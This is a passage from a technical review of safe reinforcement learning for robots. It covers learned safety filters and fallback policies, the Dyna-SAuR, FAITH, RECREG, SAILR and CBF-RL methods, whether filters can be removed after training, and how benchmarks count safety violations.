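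In 2024, Guo Ning Sue and colleagues showed that ordinary Q-learning could train a filter without a model of the dynamics. They designed a reward for which a threshold on the learned value separates acceptable from unacceptable actions, and tested the filter in simulation and on a soft robotic limb. The same year, Lavanakul and colleagues trained a policy to output a linear constraint on the action. A projection then moved the task policy's proposed action to the permitted side, as with a control barrier function, but without anyone having to derive the constraint.

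### Too few examples near failure

The main objection to all these methods is that a learned monitor is least reliable near failure, where it matters most. Networks are usually accurate where they have plenty of data, but the better the filter works, the less time the system spends near failure and the fewer new examples of danger it collects.

Training also tends to find the monitor's mistakes. The fallback learns to choose actions that the critic rates as safe, including some that it overrates. Training pushes the task policy toward such actions too if the reward is higher beyond the safety limit. If the policy proposes ten unsafe actions a second and the monitor wrongly passes one in a thousand, an unsafe action gets through about every 100 seconds.

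The recent methods respond by staying away from unfamiliar situations, by deliberately collecting data from the fallback, or by simulating what would happen next.

### Avoiding what the model cannot predict

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, count unfamiliar situations as failures when they train the filter. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts with recorded data from the machine and a definition of failure. It then repeats these steps:

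1. Seven networks learn to predict the next state from the present state and action. Where data are plentiful their predictions agree, and where data are scarce they differ.
2. A filter policy trains entirely inside this learned model. A simulated run ends if the system fails or the networks' disagreement exceeds a limit.
3. The task policy trains with the filter in place, both in the model and on the real system. It pays a penalty equal to the size of each correction.
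4. The new data improve the model, so the region in which the networks agree grows and the next filter can permit more.

The filter policy earns a reward of 1 for every step inside the safe and familiar region and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving it. With γ = 0.99, that penalty is −100, and a filter that never leaves has a value of 100. Eisele and colleagues prove that the value also gives a lower bound on the expected time before the system leaves. A value of 50 implies an average of at least 138 steps. The bound assumes that the value is correct, and it applies to the machine only as far as the learned model is accurate.

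Like Lavanakul and colleagues, they let the filter policy output a linear constraint, w·a ≥ b. The earlier method learned w and b directly, so many different outputs described the same constraint, and some constraints permitted every possible action or none. Dyna-SAuR instead outputs a vector u of length between 0 and 1 and calculates

w = u/‖u‖₂  and  b = (2‖u‖₂ − 1)·‖w‖₁

for actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The direction of u determines which side is permitted, and its length determines how much the constraint rules out. For the cart, u = −0.75 gives the constraint a ≤ −0.5, while u = −0.05 gives a ≤ 0.9. Training subtracts a small penalty for the length of u, which discourages unnecessary restrictions.

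The filter would learn little about danger from most simulated runs, so Dyna-SAuR starts many of them shortly before an earlier failure. In the cart-pole task, these runs start 10 to 50 steps before the failure, when a different action might still have prevented it. Dyna-SAuR also starts runs from states where the task policy earned high rewards, because an overcautious filter would do the most harm there.

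Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. The cart-pole has four state variables and one action, and the cart had to reach a target near the end of its track without letting the pole tilt too far. The walker has 17 state variables and six actions, and had to keep its height and torso angle within limits. Over ten runs of each task, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer training failures than the methods it was compared with, and it never failed more than once in a cart-pole run. Among the safe methods, it had the highest return on the cart-pole, and its return on the walker was similar to that of PPO-Lagrangian, a cost-budget method. A method without safety constraints had a higher return on both tasks.

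Those failure counts exclude the initial data. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without safety constraints, taking 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4,000,000 for the walker, and replaced every second action with a random one. At 500 steps per episode, the walker data amount to at least 8,000 episodes. They gave the competing methods the same number of steps before counting failures, so the comparison is fair, but a designer without existing logs would have to collect this data. The walker needs so much data because the model must be accurate for a wide range of six-dimensional actions.

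Treating disagreement between the networks as a sign of danger works only if the networks are accurate where they agree. Eisele and colleagues checked this for five successive cart-pole models on two slices of the state space. Every prediction they tested in the familiar region had an error below 0.01, and the models were also accurate well outside it. This supports their approach, but they checked only one-step predictions on the simpler task. On the walker, the return stopped improving, and they regard exploration in many dimensions as a limitation.

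In tests that removed one part of the method at a time, the compact description of the constraint mattered most. Without it, the method could not learn a useful filter for either task. Removing the penalty on the length of u left the cart-pole filter safe but too restrictive, and removing the special starting points made the cart-pole fail more often.

### Practising the fallback

Dyna-SAuR is designed to prevent failures during training. FAITH instead trains in a simulator where failures do no damage, and keeps the resulting data. Zhang and colleagues report the safety of the trained controllers, but not the number of failures during training.

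FAITH has a critic that learns the reachability margin, a backup actor that learns to maximise it, and a filter network that corrects the task policy's proposals. The filter learns by minimising

‖executed − proposed‖² + w·max(0, δ − Q(s, executed))

where δ is the required margin and w is a penalty weight that rises during training. A safe proposal costs nothing to leave alone, while an unsafe one makes the filter trade the size of the correction against the missing margin.

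The weight w has to be large enough to make the corrected action safe. Suppose the cart's policy proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s², the highest safe value is −0.5 m/s², and each reduction of 1 m/s² adds 0.1 to the margin. With w = 30, the best correction lowers the acceleration to −0.5 m/s², but with w = 15 it lowers it only to 0.25 m/s², which is still unsafe.

The same formula also works when every action is unsafe. A projection has no solution in that case, but FAITH's filter still moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising the formula exactly brings the filter within D²/w of the best achievable margin, where D is the greatest distance between two actions. For the cart, D is 2, so a weight of 400 brings the filter within 0.01 of that margin. The bound applies to the critic's estimate, which may be wrong.

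FAITH sometimes gives the backup actor control during training to gather data where they are scarce. This lets the critic learn what happens when the backup actor is in control, which is what it has to predict. A large replay buffer keeps old examples of danger after the task policy has learned to avoid it. On the humanoid, training also discourages the backup actor from choosing actions very different from those in the data, because the critic's estimates are less reliable for such actions.

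The task policy learns from reward alone, with the filter treated as part of its environment. Zhang and colleagues use Oh and colleagues' theorem to show that a perfect filter would not lower the highest return that can be achieved safely. They say that their learned filter is not perfect and has no formal guarantee.

FAITH was tested with parts removed in two small tasks. In the first, a cart between two walls is rewarded for approaching points beyond them. In the second, Car-Circle, a simulated car is rewarded for circling inside a boundary. The table gives averages over three training runs, and the cart's safety figures cover only starting states from which a safe run was possible.

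| Version of FAITH | Cart: safe runs | Cart: return | Car: safe runs | Car: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 |
| No data from the backup actor | 83.9% | −221.6 | 97.7% | 18.2 |
| Task policy trained without the filter | 97.5% | −230.5 | 98.4% | 9.0 |
| Search over 1,025 sampled actions in place of the filter network | 100% | −220.7 | 96.9% | 18.8 |
| A quarter of the penalty weight | 0.01% | −208.2 | 95.3% | 19.0 |

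The backup data clearly help, although the cart's result without them varied a lot between runs. The penalty weight can matter even more. When it was set to a quarter of its normal value, the filter let the cart hit a wall in almost every run. The complete method scored close to the analytically optimal controller's −219.4.

The largest test used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to follow speed commands without letting any part of its body enter a protected area, such as the space around a person. Falling over did not count as unsafe. As a hand-designed alternative, Zhang and colleagues used a barrier function that treats the whole robot as a disc able to change velocity instantly.

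FAITH kept the robot out of the protected area in 99.95% of 4,096 walking trials and earned 97% of the unfiltered policy's return. The unfiltered policy was safe in 80.4% of trials. The hand-designed filter did surprisingly well, given that it uses a simple model of a robot too complicated for exact analysis. At its cautious settings, it was also safe in 99.95% of trials, but its returns were 8–11% below FAITH's. At a less cautious setting, it almost equalled FAITH's return and was safe in 99.71% of trials.

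The comparison was also close when the robot was pushed at the start. FAITH was safe in 85.5% of trials and the best hand-designed setting in 84.5%, but FAITH's return was about 30% lower. FAITH had learned to fall away from the protected area when it could not keep its balance. In trials where every method failed, it intruded into that area slightly less on average than any other method. The physical robot also fell away from a row of boxes after a strong push, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how reliably it does so.

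### Simulating ahead with a risk budget

Goodall and Belardinelli try to recover some of the guarantees that learned safeguards lack. Their method, RECREG, trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. A crash that is certain to happen counts fully however far away it is, because the method does not discount later violations. As in shielding, an automaton can track rules that depend on past events.

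RECREG passes a proposed action only if the probability of a later violation is below a limit εₜ. This probability is calculated as if the backup takes over at the next step, so a reckless task policy does not make the action look riskier, and the objection to Recovery RL does not apply. The limits for all steps must add up to no more than a total budget ε. For example, a budget of 5% over 100 steps could allow 0.05% per step.

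Goodall and Belardinelli state a theorem that the total probability of a violation is at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof adds up the risks of the actions the filter passes, but it appears to omit violations that happen while the backup is in control before the filter has passed any action. Their assumptions allow that risk to be almost ε as well, so the proof supports a limit of 2ε, or ε if the backup is completely safe at the start.

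The theorem requires a correct risk estimate, which RECREG can obtain in three ways when states and actions can be listed in a table. The exact mode uses known transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them by counting what happened after each action, and the model-free mode learns the risk directly. All three assume a fixed number of steps is enough to reveal whether an action is too risky. The exact mode is safe from the first step of training, while the model-free guarantee holds only after learning has converged.

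The model-based guarantee applies after the learner has tried every action in every state about

(H/ε′)²·|S|·log(|A||S|/δ)

times, leaving out a constant factor. Here H is the number of steps to look ahead, ε′ is the permitted error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the estimate is wrong. One of the test tasks is a grid of 400 squares with five actions, a look-ahead of four steps and a risk budget of 5%. Even if a single step could use the whole budget and δ were 5%, the formula would require about 27 million trials of each action in each square. Those trials include moves into the lava that the agent is supposed to avoid. The theorem therefore says little about safety while the learner is still collecting this data.

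The tabular tests show how much the risk estimate matters. In a small Pac-Man game with 8,124 states, the target was to avoid the ghost in 99% of episodes. With the exact mode, the agent avoided it in 99.7% and almost always collected the food. The rate was only 89.4% with the model-free mode and 98.4% with the model-based mode, but the model-based agent's average return was 0.06 out of a possible 1. In most of the smaller tasks, the learned modes met their targets or came close.

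For continuous control, RECREG replaces the table with DreamerV3, a learned model that predicts future observations, rewards and violations. Before each action, RECREG simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy 512 times, usually for 30 steps. If the average estimated risk is above 1%, the backup policy acts instead. These simulations estimate the consequences of the specific action proposed, but the model has learned from the same scarce data. RECREG also has no equivalent of Dyna-SAuR's check for unfamiliar situations.

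Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this version loses the theorem's guarantee because the risk limit is set freely. A limit of 1% on each of 1,000 steps adds up to 10, so even with a perfect model, the theorem would not rule out a violation in every episode.

RECREG was tested on three Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated vehicle uses only camera images to steer past hazards to a goal. Compared with DreamerV3 without a safeguard, it reduced the violation rate by a factor of about 9 to 23, but it also lowered the return by 22% in the easiest task and by around 60% in the other two. Approximate model-based shielding, an earlier method that also simulates ahead, performed almost identically, with fewer violations in two tasks and more in the third.

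## Whether the safeguard can be removed after training

RECREG must run 512 simulations before every action for as long as the machine operates. Some researchers would rather train a policy that is safe by itself, using a safeguard only during training or not at all.

The reasons for removing the safeguard after training are mostly practical. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) timed both parts of a safety-filtered controller for a simulated car. The neural network took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action, while the safety controller took 0.39 seconds to check it. The car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds, so the check was 13 times too slow for real-time use.

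A filter also has to know the machine's state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, lists among a filter's requirements up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. These are hard to provide on a walking robot with noisy sensors and little spare computing power. Frequent switching between the policy and the fallback can also make the motion jerky.

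### Constrained learning

Constrained learning never overrides the policy. It uses a cost budget B, as described at the start, and changes only how the policy is trained. In a Lagrangian method, the policy maximises its return minus w times its expected cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight w, called the Lagrange multiplier:

w ← max(0, w + k·(C − B))

Here C is the average cost per episode in the batch and k is a step size. The penalty grows while C is above the budget and shrinks while it is below.

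Violations occur during training because w responds only to costs that the machine has already incurred. Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode, k is 0.01 and w starts at 0, so the first policy is trained with no penalty for unsafe steps. If it spends 225 steps per episode in a hazard, w rises to 2, and the policy begins to change only after that. The weight keeps rising until the cost is within budget, and by then the weight may be too high. If so, the policy becomes overcautious, w falls, and the cost can climb above the budget again.

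Before each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that are similar to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the budget. The policies must be similar because the estimates come from the current policy's data and become unreliable for very different policies. CPO can still exceed the budget when its estimates are wrong or the initial policy is already over it.

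### Intervening during training and penalising the learner

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, wanted safety during training as well as afterwards. Their algorithm, SAILR, uses a backup policy that is safe from the starting state. It also needs an estimate, Q_risk(s, a), of the discounted probability of failure if the machine takes action a and the backup controls it from then on. The backup takes over when

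Q_risk(s, a) − Q_risk(s, backup) > η

The left-hand side is the action's advantage, or how much riskier the action is than the backup's. Recovery RL instead compares the risk itself with a threshold. The two rules differ most where the backup cannot help. When the cart is 0.4 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, a crash is certain and every action has a risk close to 1. Recovery RL would trigger the backup, whereas SAILR with η = 0.05 would leave the policy in control.

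Wagener and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it lets the learner explore where intervention would not help. On hardware it could be a drawback, since SAILR treats all crashes the same regardless of impact speed. Full braking would reduce the cart's impact speed to 0.45 m/s, while full acceleration would raise it to 1.34 m/s.

When the backup takes over, it steers the real machine to safety, but the learner's record of the episode ends there with a reward of −1. Rewards otherwise lie between 0 and 1, so the learner loses all later reward and receives a penalty. A standard algorithm such as PPO can then train on these records without an explicit constraint.

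The best policy for this penalised problem never triggers an intervention if the rule allows at least one action in every state. SAILR's rule meets this condition whenever η is at least zero, because the action with the lowest estimated risk cannot be riskier than the backup's. Under a rule without this property, a policy might earn enough reward on the way to a forbidden region to outweigh the penalty.

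The guarantee for the policy without its backup depends on how well training has succeeded. If the policy's return in the penalised problem is within ε of the best possible, then

discounted failure probability ≤ Q_risk(start, backup) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

where σ allows for errors in the risk estimate. With an exact estimate and η = 0, the policy is therefore as safe as the backup, apart from ε.

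This guarantee covers a policy running without the safeguard, but it is hard to use. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of only 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the bound. The return can be as high as 100, so a shortfall of 0.01 is only one part in ten thousand, yet it adds another percentage point. Nobody can normally verify that a deep network is this close to optimal. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would divide the contribution of ε by 100, but would also loosen the bound on performance.

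Under that bound, with the original penalty, the learned policy's return is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε lower than any other policy's, where P is the discounted probability that the other policy would trigger an intervention. If P is 1%, the first term is 2% of the maximum possible return. The loss can be larger when the best policy would often trigger interventions.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. A point robot earned reward for following a circle at speed but had to stay in a region smaller than the circle. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, earned reward for speed but had to keep one of its links within a height range. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer safety violations during training than CPO and a Lagrangian method, and its return after training was comparable to CPO's.

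One version of SAILR had no violations on the half-cheetah during training, but its policy was consistently unsafe once the backup was removed. This version predicted the link's height only one step ahead. By the time it intervened, probably no action could have satisfied the rule, so the policy could not learn to avoid the intervention. The versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without the backup. A lack of violations during training can therefore be due to the safeguard rather than the policy.

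### Repairing a trained policy

Zhou and colleagues start with a policy that already performs well but is sometimes unsafe. They pair it with a safety controller that uses a model to check whether some sequence of actions could keep the system safe for the next several steps. If not, it replaces the policy's action with its own.

In the simplest form of repair, the policy and safety controller control the machine together for a while, and the policy then learns to copy the executed actions. This repeats until the safety controller no longer intervenes. However, the policy also copies the safety controller's clumsy actions. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting performance loss, which can grow with the square of the episode length when interventions are frequent.

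The improved method makes the smallest change it can. It adjusts the safe trajectories from the simple repair towards what the original policy would have done, while keeping every point within the safety limits. The policy then trains on the adjusted trajectories. The method requires access to the network's parameters but not to its original training data.

In a test of both methods, a simulated car drove through a roundabout with an icy patch. Under the original policy, the car had a target speed of 8 m/s and slid out of its lane. With the safety controller switched on, it returned to its lane, but its speed fell as low as 1.2 m/s. After the minimal repair, the car recovered from the skid without the safety controller, and its speed never fell below 5.2 m/s. After the simple repair, it also recovered, but its speed fell to 2.4 m/s.

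Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice. The simply repaired policy still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, while the minimally repaired one stayed in its lane. So learning from interventions can make a policy unsafe in conditions it used to handle.

The evidence that a repaired policy is safe comes from sampled runs. In the driving experiment, the repair could stop after ten runs without an intervention. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result would be compatible with a policy that needs intervention in as many as 26% of runs.

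### Filtering only in simulation

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) filter the policy's actions during training in simulation, then run the policy on a humanoid robot without the filter. The filter uses a control barrier function for a simplified model of the robot, such as a point whose velocity the controller sets directly. It projects actions in closed form, which is fast enough for 4,096 simulated robots to train at once.

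Training also adds a safety reward, similar in purpose to the penalties that counter action aliasing. One of its terms depends on how much the filter changes the proposed velocity:

exp(−‖proposed − executed‖²/σ²) − 1

The safety reward is 0 when the filter does nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. In a two-dimensional navigation task, σ was 0.5 and the safety reward had a weight of 100. A correction of 0.5 therefore reduced the total reward by about 63 points, while one step straight towards the goal at full speed added 20.

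Yang and colleagues prove a result about simulators, which move in steps of length Δt although the barrier condition assumes continuous motion. For the simplified model under the filter, the margin after n steps satisfies

hₙ ≥ (1 − αΔt)ⁿ·h₀ − μ(Δt)/(αΔt)

The last term is the error from the time steps, which vanishes as Δt approaches zero. The theorem justifies using the continuous formula in training, but it gives no guarantee for the policy once the filter is removed.

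The evidence for removal is therefore experimental. In the navigation task, the robot had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Safety measures in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
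| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Training with the filter alone produced a policy that depended on it. Without the filter, this policy did worse than one trained with no safety measures, presumably because it had never experienced a collision. The safety reward largely solved this problem, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

The filter also contributed little to the bare policy's success in this test, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could be due to chance in 1,000 trials. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, so training with both measures may make the bare policy more robust.

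On the Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy running without the safeguard slowed or turned to avoid obstacles even when its speed command would have caused a collision. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, while a policy trained without the barrier function stumbled on them. These demonstrations show that the approach can work, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many attempts the robot made, so the failure rate is unknown.

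The case for removing a filter is stronger for stairs than for obstacles. On stairs, the barrier function used the distance from the robot's foot to the next step, which is available exactly in simulation. The real robot had no terrain sensor and estimated the stairs from its own body's movement, so it could not have run the same filter. It still needed a camera to locate obstacles, so removing the filter did not remove the need for accurate perception.

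### Handing over control without a safety constraint

A method that removes a helper after training is not necessarily a safety method. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) starts with a baseline controller that reaches a goal reliably but inefficiently. At each step, either the baseline or the learner acts. The learner acts if its critic's estimate exceeds the best so far in the episode by a set amount. Otherwise, it acts with a probability that declines within each episode but rises over the course of training, until the learner makes every decision.

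Bolychev and colleagues say that the method does not impose safety constraints or guarantee that the policy satisfies any. The baseline is not a safe fallback either. In a simulated underwater task, it always reached the goal but often drove through a contaminated area, to an average depth of 0.54. The best learned policy reached the goal in 99.45% of episodes and reduced that depth to 0.005, because the reward penalised contamination.

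In the other task, a robot had to collect a moving treasure on its way to the goal. The baseline always reached the goal but collected the treasure only 17% of the time. The learned policies almost always collected it, but they reached the goal in only 85% or 94% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm. Removing the baseline can therefore reduce reliability, even if overall performance improves.

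Their theorem for the independent learner limits this loss. Suppose the robot settles near the goal with probability 1 − ε while the baseline can still help. Let Δ be the expected largest distance between its path with the baseline and its path without it. Without the baseline, the robot then settles within an extra distance δ of the same region with probability at least

1 − ε − Δ/δ

If ε is 1%, Δ is 0.05 m and δ is 0.5 m, the probability is at least 89%. The theorem covers only where the robot ends up, so it doesn't rule out a path through a wall of a forbidden area.

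### The case for keeping the filter

The theorem of Oh and colleagues guarantees safety and the best safe return only if the filter used in training stays in place. In the cart example, action aliasing means that a policy that always proposes full acceleration near the wall can earn exactly as much as one that proposes the highest safe value, but the first policy crashes when the filter is removed. The 38.7% success rate in the navigation task is what one would expect from this argument.

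In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) extended the theorem to games between two robots. They prove that if both robots use perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies, meaning neither robot could do better by switching to another safe strategy. They call using the same filter in training and deployment "critical" to their method, S2C.

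The test was a game between two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots on a 5.2 by 3 m field. Each robot tried to reach the other's end first and lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. S2C first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the task policy with the filter in place, without penalizing interventions.

S2C won 76.5% of its simulated games and avoided violations in 90.0%. The eight alternatives were four policies trained by other means, including CPO and a Lagrangian method, each tested with and without S2C's filter added after training. The best of them won 56.0% of its games. Adding the filter raised the Lagrangian policy's rate of violation-free games from 69.1% to 91.5%, slightly above S2C's, but raised its win rate only from 37.2% to 44.6%. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter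 kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

Adding the filter after training did more harm in a second game, in which one robot attacked and the other defended. For a policy trained in episodes that ended at the first violation, the filter cut the win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making the policy any safer. PS2-RL's quadrotor likewise tracked its path much less accurately when Yun and colleagues added the projection only after training.

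Wu and colleagues also tested the real robot against a person. In ten rounds as attacker, S2C scored seven times and had two violations, while the best alternative scored five times and had four. Ten rounds are too few to show which of those two methods is better, but the weaker methods did far worse, and CPO had a violation in every round.

These results are good evidence against adding a filter late, but they are little evidence about removing one. Wu and colleagues never tested S2C's own policy with the filter off, nor did they test a policy penalized for interventions during training, as in SAILR and CBF-RL. S2C's policy would probably do badly without the filter because its training did not penalize interventions themselves, but a policy trained with such a penalty might not.

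### Tests that would settle the question

The most informative experiment would run the same policy with and without its filter, first in familiar conditions and then in changed ones. Yang and colleagues come closest to this. Under random disturbances, their policy succeeded in 99.0% of layouts with the filter and 91.7% without it, but it had already experienced such disturbances in training.

Policies can also be compared with the filter on and off on real robots. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports an average task success rate of about 80% either way. Its policies learned by imitation rather than RL, but the result shows that a runtime filter need not reduce performance.

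The changed conditions should include some that affect only the policy and some that also invalidate the filter. If someone moves the cart's target, the policy may make mistakes, but the braking calculation remains correct and the filter should still prevent a crash. If the wheels are wet, the filter may fail too. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a filter keeps acting outside its design conditions but no longer guarantees anything. An unfiltered policy trained on slippery floors might even do better there than a policy whose filter uses the wrong model.

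Robust training and a runtime safeguard may also each catch failures that the other misses. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) proposes this for drones with unreliable satellite positioning, but its experiments add the safeguard only to a normally trained policy.

The lower the acceptable failure rate, the more trials are needed. A thousand runs are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 7%. Showing with 95% confidence that the policy without the safeguard fails less than once in a thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs with no failures.

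Engineers can do much of this testing without switching the filter off. Until the filter first intervenes, the policy behaves exactly as it would without it, so the failure rate without the filter cannot exceed the failure rate with it plus the share of runs in which it intervenes. If the filter intervenes in 2 of 1,000 runs and none of the runs fails, removing it could have caused at most two failures. If it intervenes in half of the runs, engineers need to test without the filter, preferably in a simulator, to find out whether the policy would have recovered by itself.

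## How safety and performance are measured on continuous-control benchmarks

Researchers test most of these methods in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Some use a shared test suite that supplies the robots, the tasks and the definition of harm, while others build their own tasks. A phrase such as "zero violations" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

### Shared test suites

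OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 with three simulated robots and three tasks. A robot earns reward for progress on its task and incurs a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. Safety Gym depended on a software package whose maintainers stopped updating it after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced that package, added robots and tasks, and made the camera images more realistic. Its robots drive or walk to goals, push boxes, press buttons and run in circles. They incur costs for entering hazard areas, touching pillars, knocking over vases, crossing walls or exceeding a speed limit. The suite also includes moving objects called "gremlins".

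Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare RL with traditional control engineering. The suite supplies the equations describing each machine, which an engineer needs to design a fallback or a barrier function. It can also add repeatable disturbances to the controls, the measurements and the machine's inertia. Safety Gymnasium doesn't supply equations, so Oh and colleagues had to learn their fallback from simulated experience.

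*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer suite released in June 2026, runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor, which makes it 25 to 180 times faster than Safety Gymnasium at its peak. It offers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Some are familiar and others are new, such as one where a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling. The paper tests seven safe RL methods against a cost budget of 25, but none of them has a fallback or a filter. It also lists two suites from 2025, HASARD and SafeOR-Gym, but these cover a first-person video game and operations research.

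Researchers who compare filters therefore tend to choose their own smaller tasks. Krasowski and colleagues published a survey and benchmark of provably safe RL in 2023, and Kasaura and colleagues compared several ways of correcting actions that same year. According to Markgraf and colleagues, the comparison by Kasaura and colleagues mainly covered deterministic policies and safety limits that stay the same in every state. Markgraf and colleagues' own experiments also include stochastic policies and limits that depend on the state.

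### The tasks behind the main results

Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated tasks:

| Task | The policy controls | Safety limits | Training steps | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Force on the cart | Cart within 0.5 m of the centre, pole within 45° of upright | 200,000 | 500 steps |
| Blood glucose | Insulin dose | Glucose between 10 and 1,000 mg/dL | 100,000 | 200 steps |
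| Quadrotor | Four thrusts | Within 5 m of the centre along each horizontal axis, height from 0 to 5 m | 1,000,000 | 1,000 steps |
| Quadruped | Six accelerations | Height from 0.16 to 0.8 m | 500,000 | 3,000 steps |

The quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, must fly to a point 1 m further along each axis. The quadruped must walk to a pick-up zone and then to a delivery zone, over ground with blocks up to 4 cm high. Cao and colleagues also mention limits on the quadrotor's attitude and the quadruped's speed, but their definitions of the two tasks omit these limits.

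Some of these limits are very loose. Doctors treat a glucose level below 54 mg/dL as serious, but a drop to 40 would not count as a violation. The reward discourages such low levels, so a good policy should avoid them, but a violation count of zero does not show that the policy avoided them.

Oh and colleagues used one robot, a car with two driven wheels, on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In the first, the car drives past four pillars to a goal, all inside a square wall. In the second, it earns reward for following a circle quickly without crossing a wall. It senses its surroundings with 16 laser beams for each type of object. The walls, pillars and goal never move, and only the robot's starting position varies, so a policy may partly learn that specific layout. The standard goal task is harder because the goal moves to a new random place each time the robot reaches it.

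Markgraf and colleagues used four tasks. The policy balances a pendulum in the first and a quadrotor in the second. The quadrotor has six state variables and moves only in a vertical plane. In the third task, the policy steers a point robot around three obstacles, at least one of which always stands between the start and the goal. In the fourth, it runs a building's battery and heat pump, and must keep the temperature between 18 and 24 °C while spending little on electricity.

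### Counting violations

A violation count depends on the counting rule. If a cart rolls past its limit and stays there for 200 steps, a researcher who counts steps records 200 violations, while one who counts excursions records one. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a Lagrangian method averaged about 263,000 violations in a million training steps on the quadrotor. Without the counting rule, a reader cannot tell whether that means 263,000 crashes or a smaller number of long excursions.

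Costs can also grow with the harm, so the same total means different things in different tasks. In one CRAX task, a two-legged robot incurs a cost when its foot lands in a hazard, and the cost grows with the square of the foot's distance from the hazard's edge. A foot halfway to the centre incurs a quarter of the cost of one at the centre. In another task, a six-legged robot incurs a fixed cost for each forbidden foot that touches the ground. Tomilin and colleagues apply the same cost budget of 25 to both tasks.

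Violation counts also depend on when counting starts. Oh and colleagues report no violations with their rollout-based filter while the task policy was learning, but that count excludes the fallback's earlier training. The fallback trained for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 for the two task policies. They also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations. Failures in these earlier runs did no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot they would have mattered as much as later ones.

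Tomilin and colleagues measure safety during training by how far the cost exceeds the budget. If C(t) is the average cost per episode after t training steps, B is the budget and T is the length of training, their measure is

cumulative violation = (1/(B·T)) · ∫ max(C(t) − B, 0) dt

On this measure, a method with a safety cost of 50 per episode for the first half of training and zero afterwards scores 0.5, while a method with a cost of 24 per episode throughout scores 0, even though it may have been unsafe in every episode. "Zero violation" here is therefore much weaker than the zero that Oh and colleagues report.

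The measure does expose problems that a test of the finished policy would miss. When a humanoid had to run below a speed limit, all four methods that Tomilin and colleagues analysed met the budget at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier.

Tests of the finished policy are often too short to catch rare failures. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy over 128 episodes, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of the average cost. But if a safety filter had no failures in 128 episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

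### Cost budgets and zero violations

Methods with a cost budget and methods with a hard constraint solve different problems, so no single number can rank them fairly. On each CRAX task, the winner is the method with the highest return among those with a cost below 25. Lowering the cost from 24 to 0 brings no benefit under this rule, and a method that gives up any return to do so may no longer win.

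Tomilin and colleagues used Lagrangian versions of SAC and PPO to train a four-legged robot to run under a speed limit. The SAC version settled at a cost of 0.4, while the PPO version used most of the cost budget and earned a higher return. PPO ranks higher under the benchmark's rule, but an engineer whose robot must not exceed the limit would probably prefer SAC, even though its cost was still above zero.

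Ranking by violations alone is unfair to methods that work to a cost budget. A Lagrangian method, for example, relaxes its penalty by design whenever the cost is below the budget.

Setting the budget to zero does not solve the problem either. The update for the penalty weight then becomes

w ← w + k·C

and since the cost C is never negative, the weight can only grow. Every accident makes the policy permanently more cautious, even after it has learned to avoid that kind of accident.

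The methods also start with different information. Cao and colleagues gave every policy the same measurements in the cart-pole task, which removes one source of unfairness. But AutoSafe had a fallback that an engineer designed from a model of the machine, while the Lagrangian method had to learn what was unsafe from its own violations. The comparison is useful to someone who already has such a model, but it does not show which algorithm learns better from the same information.

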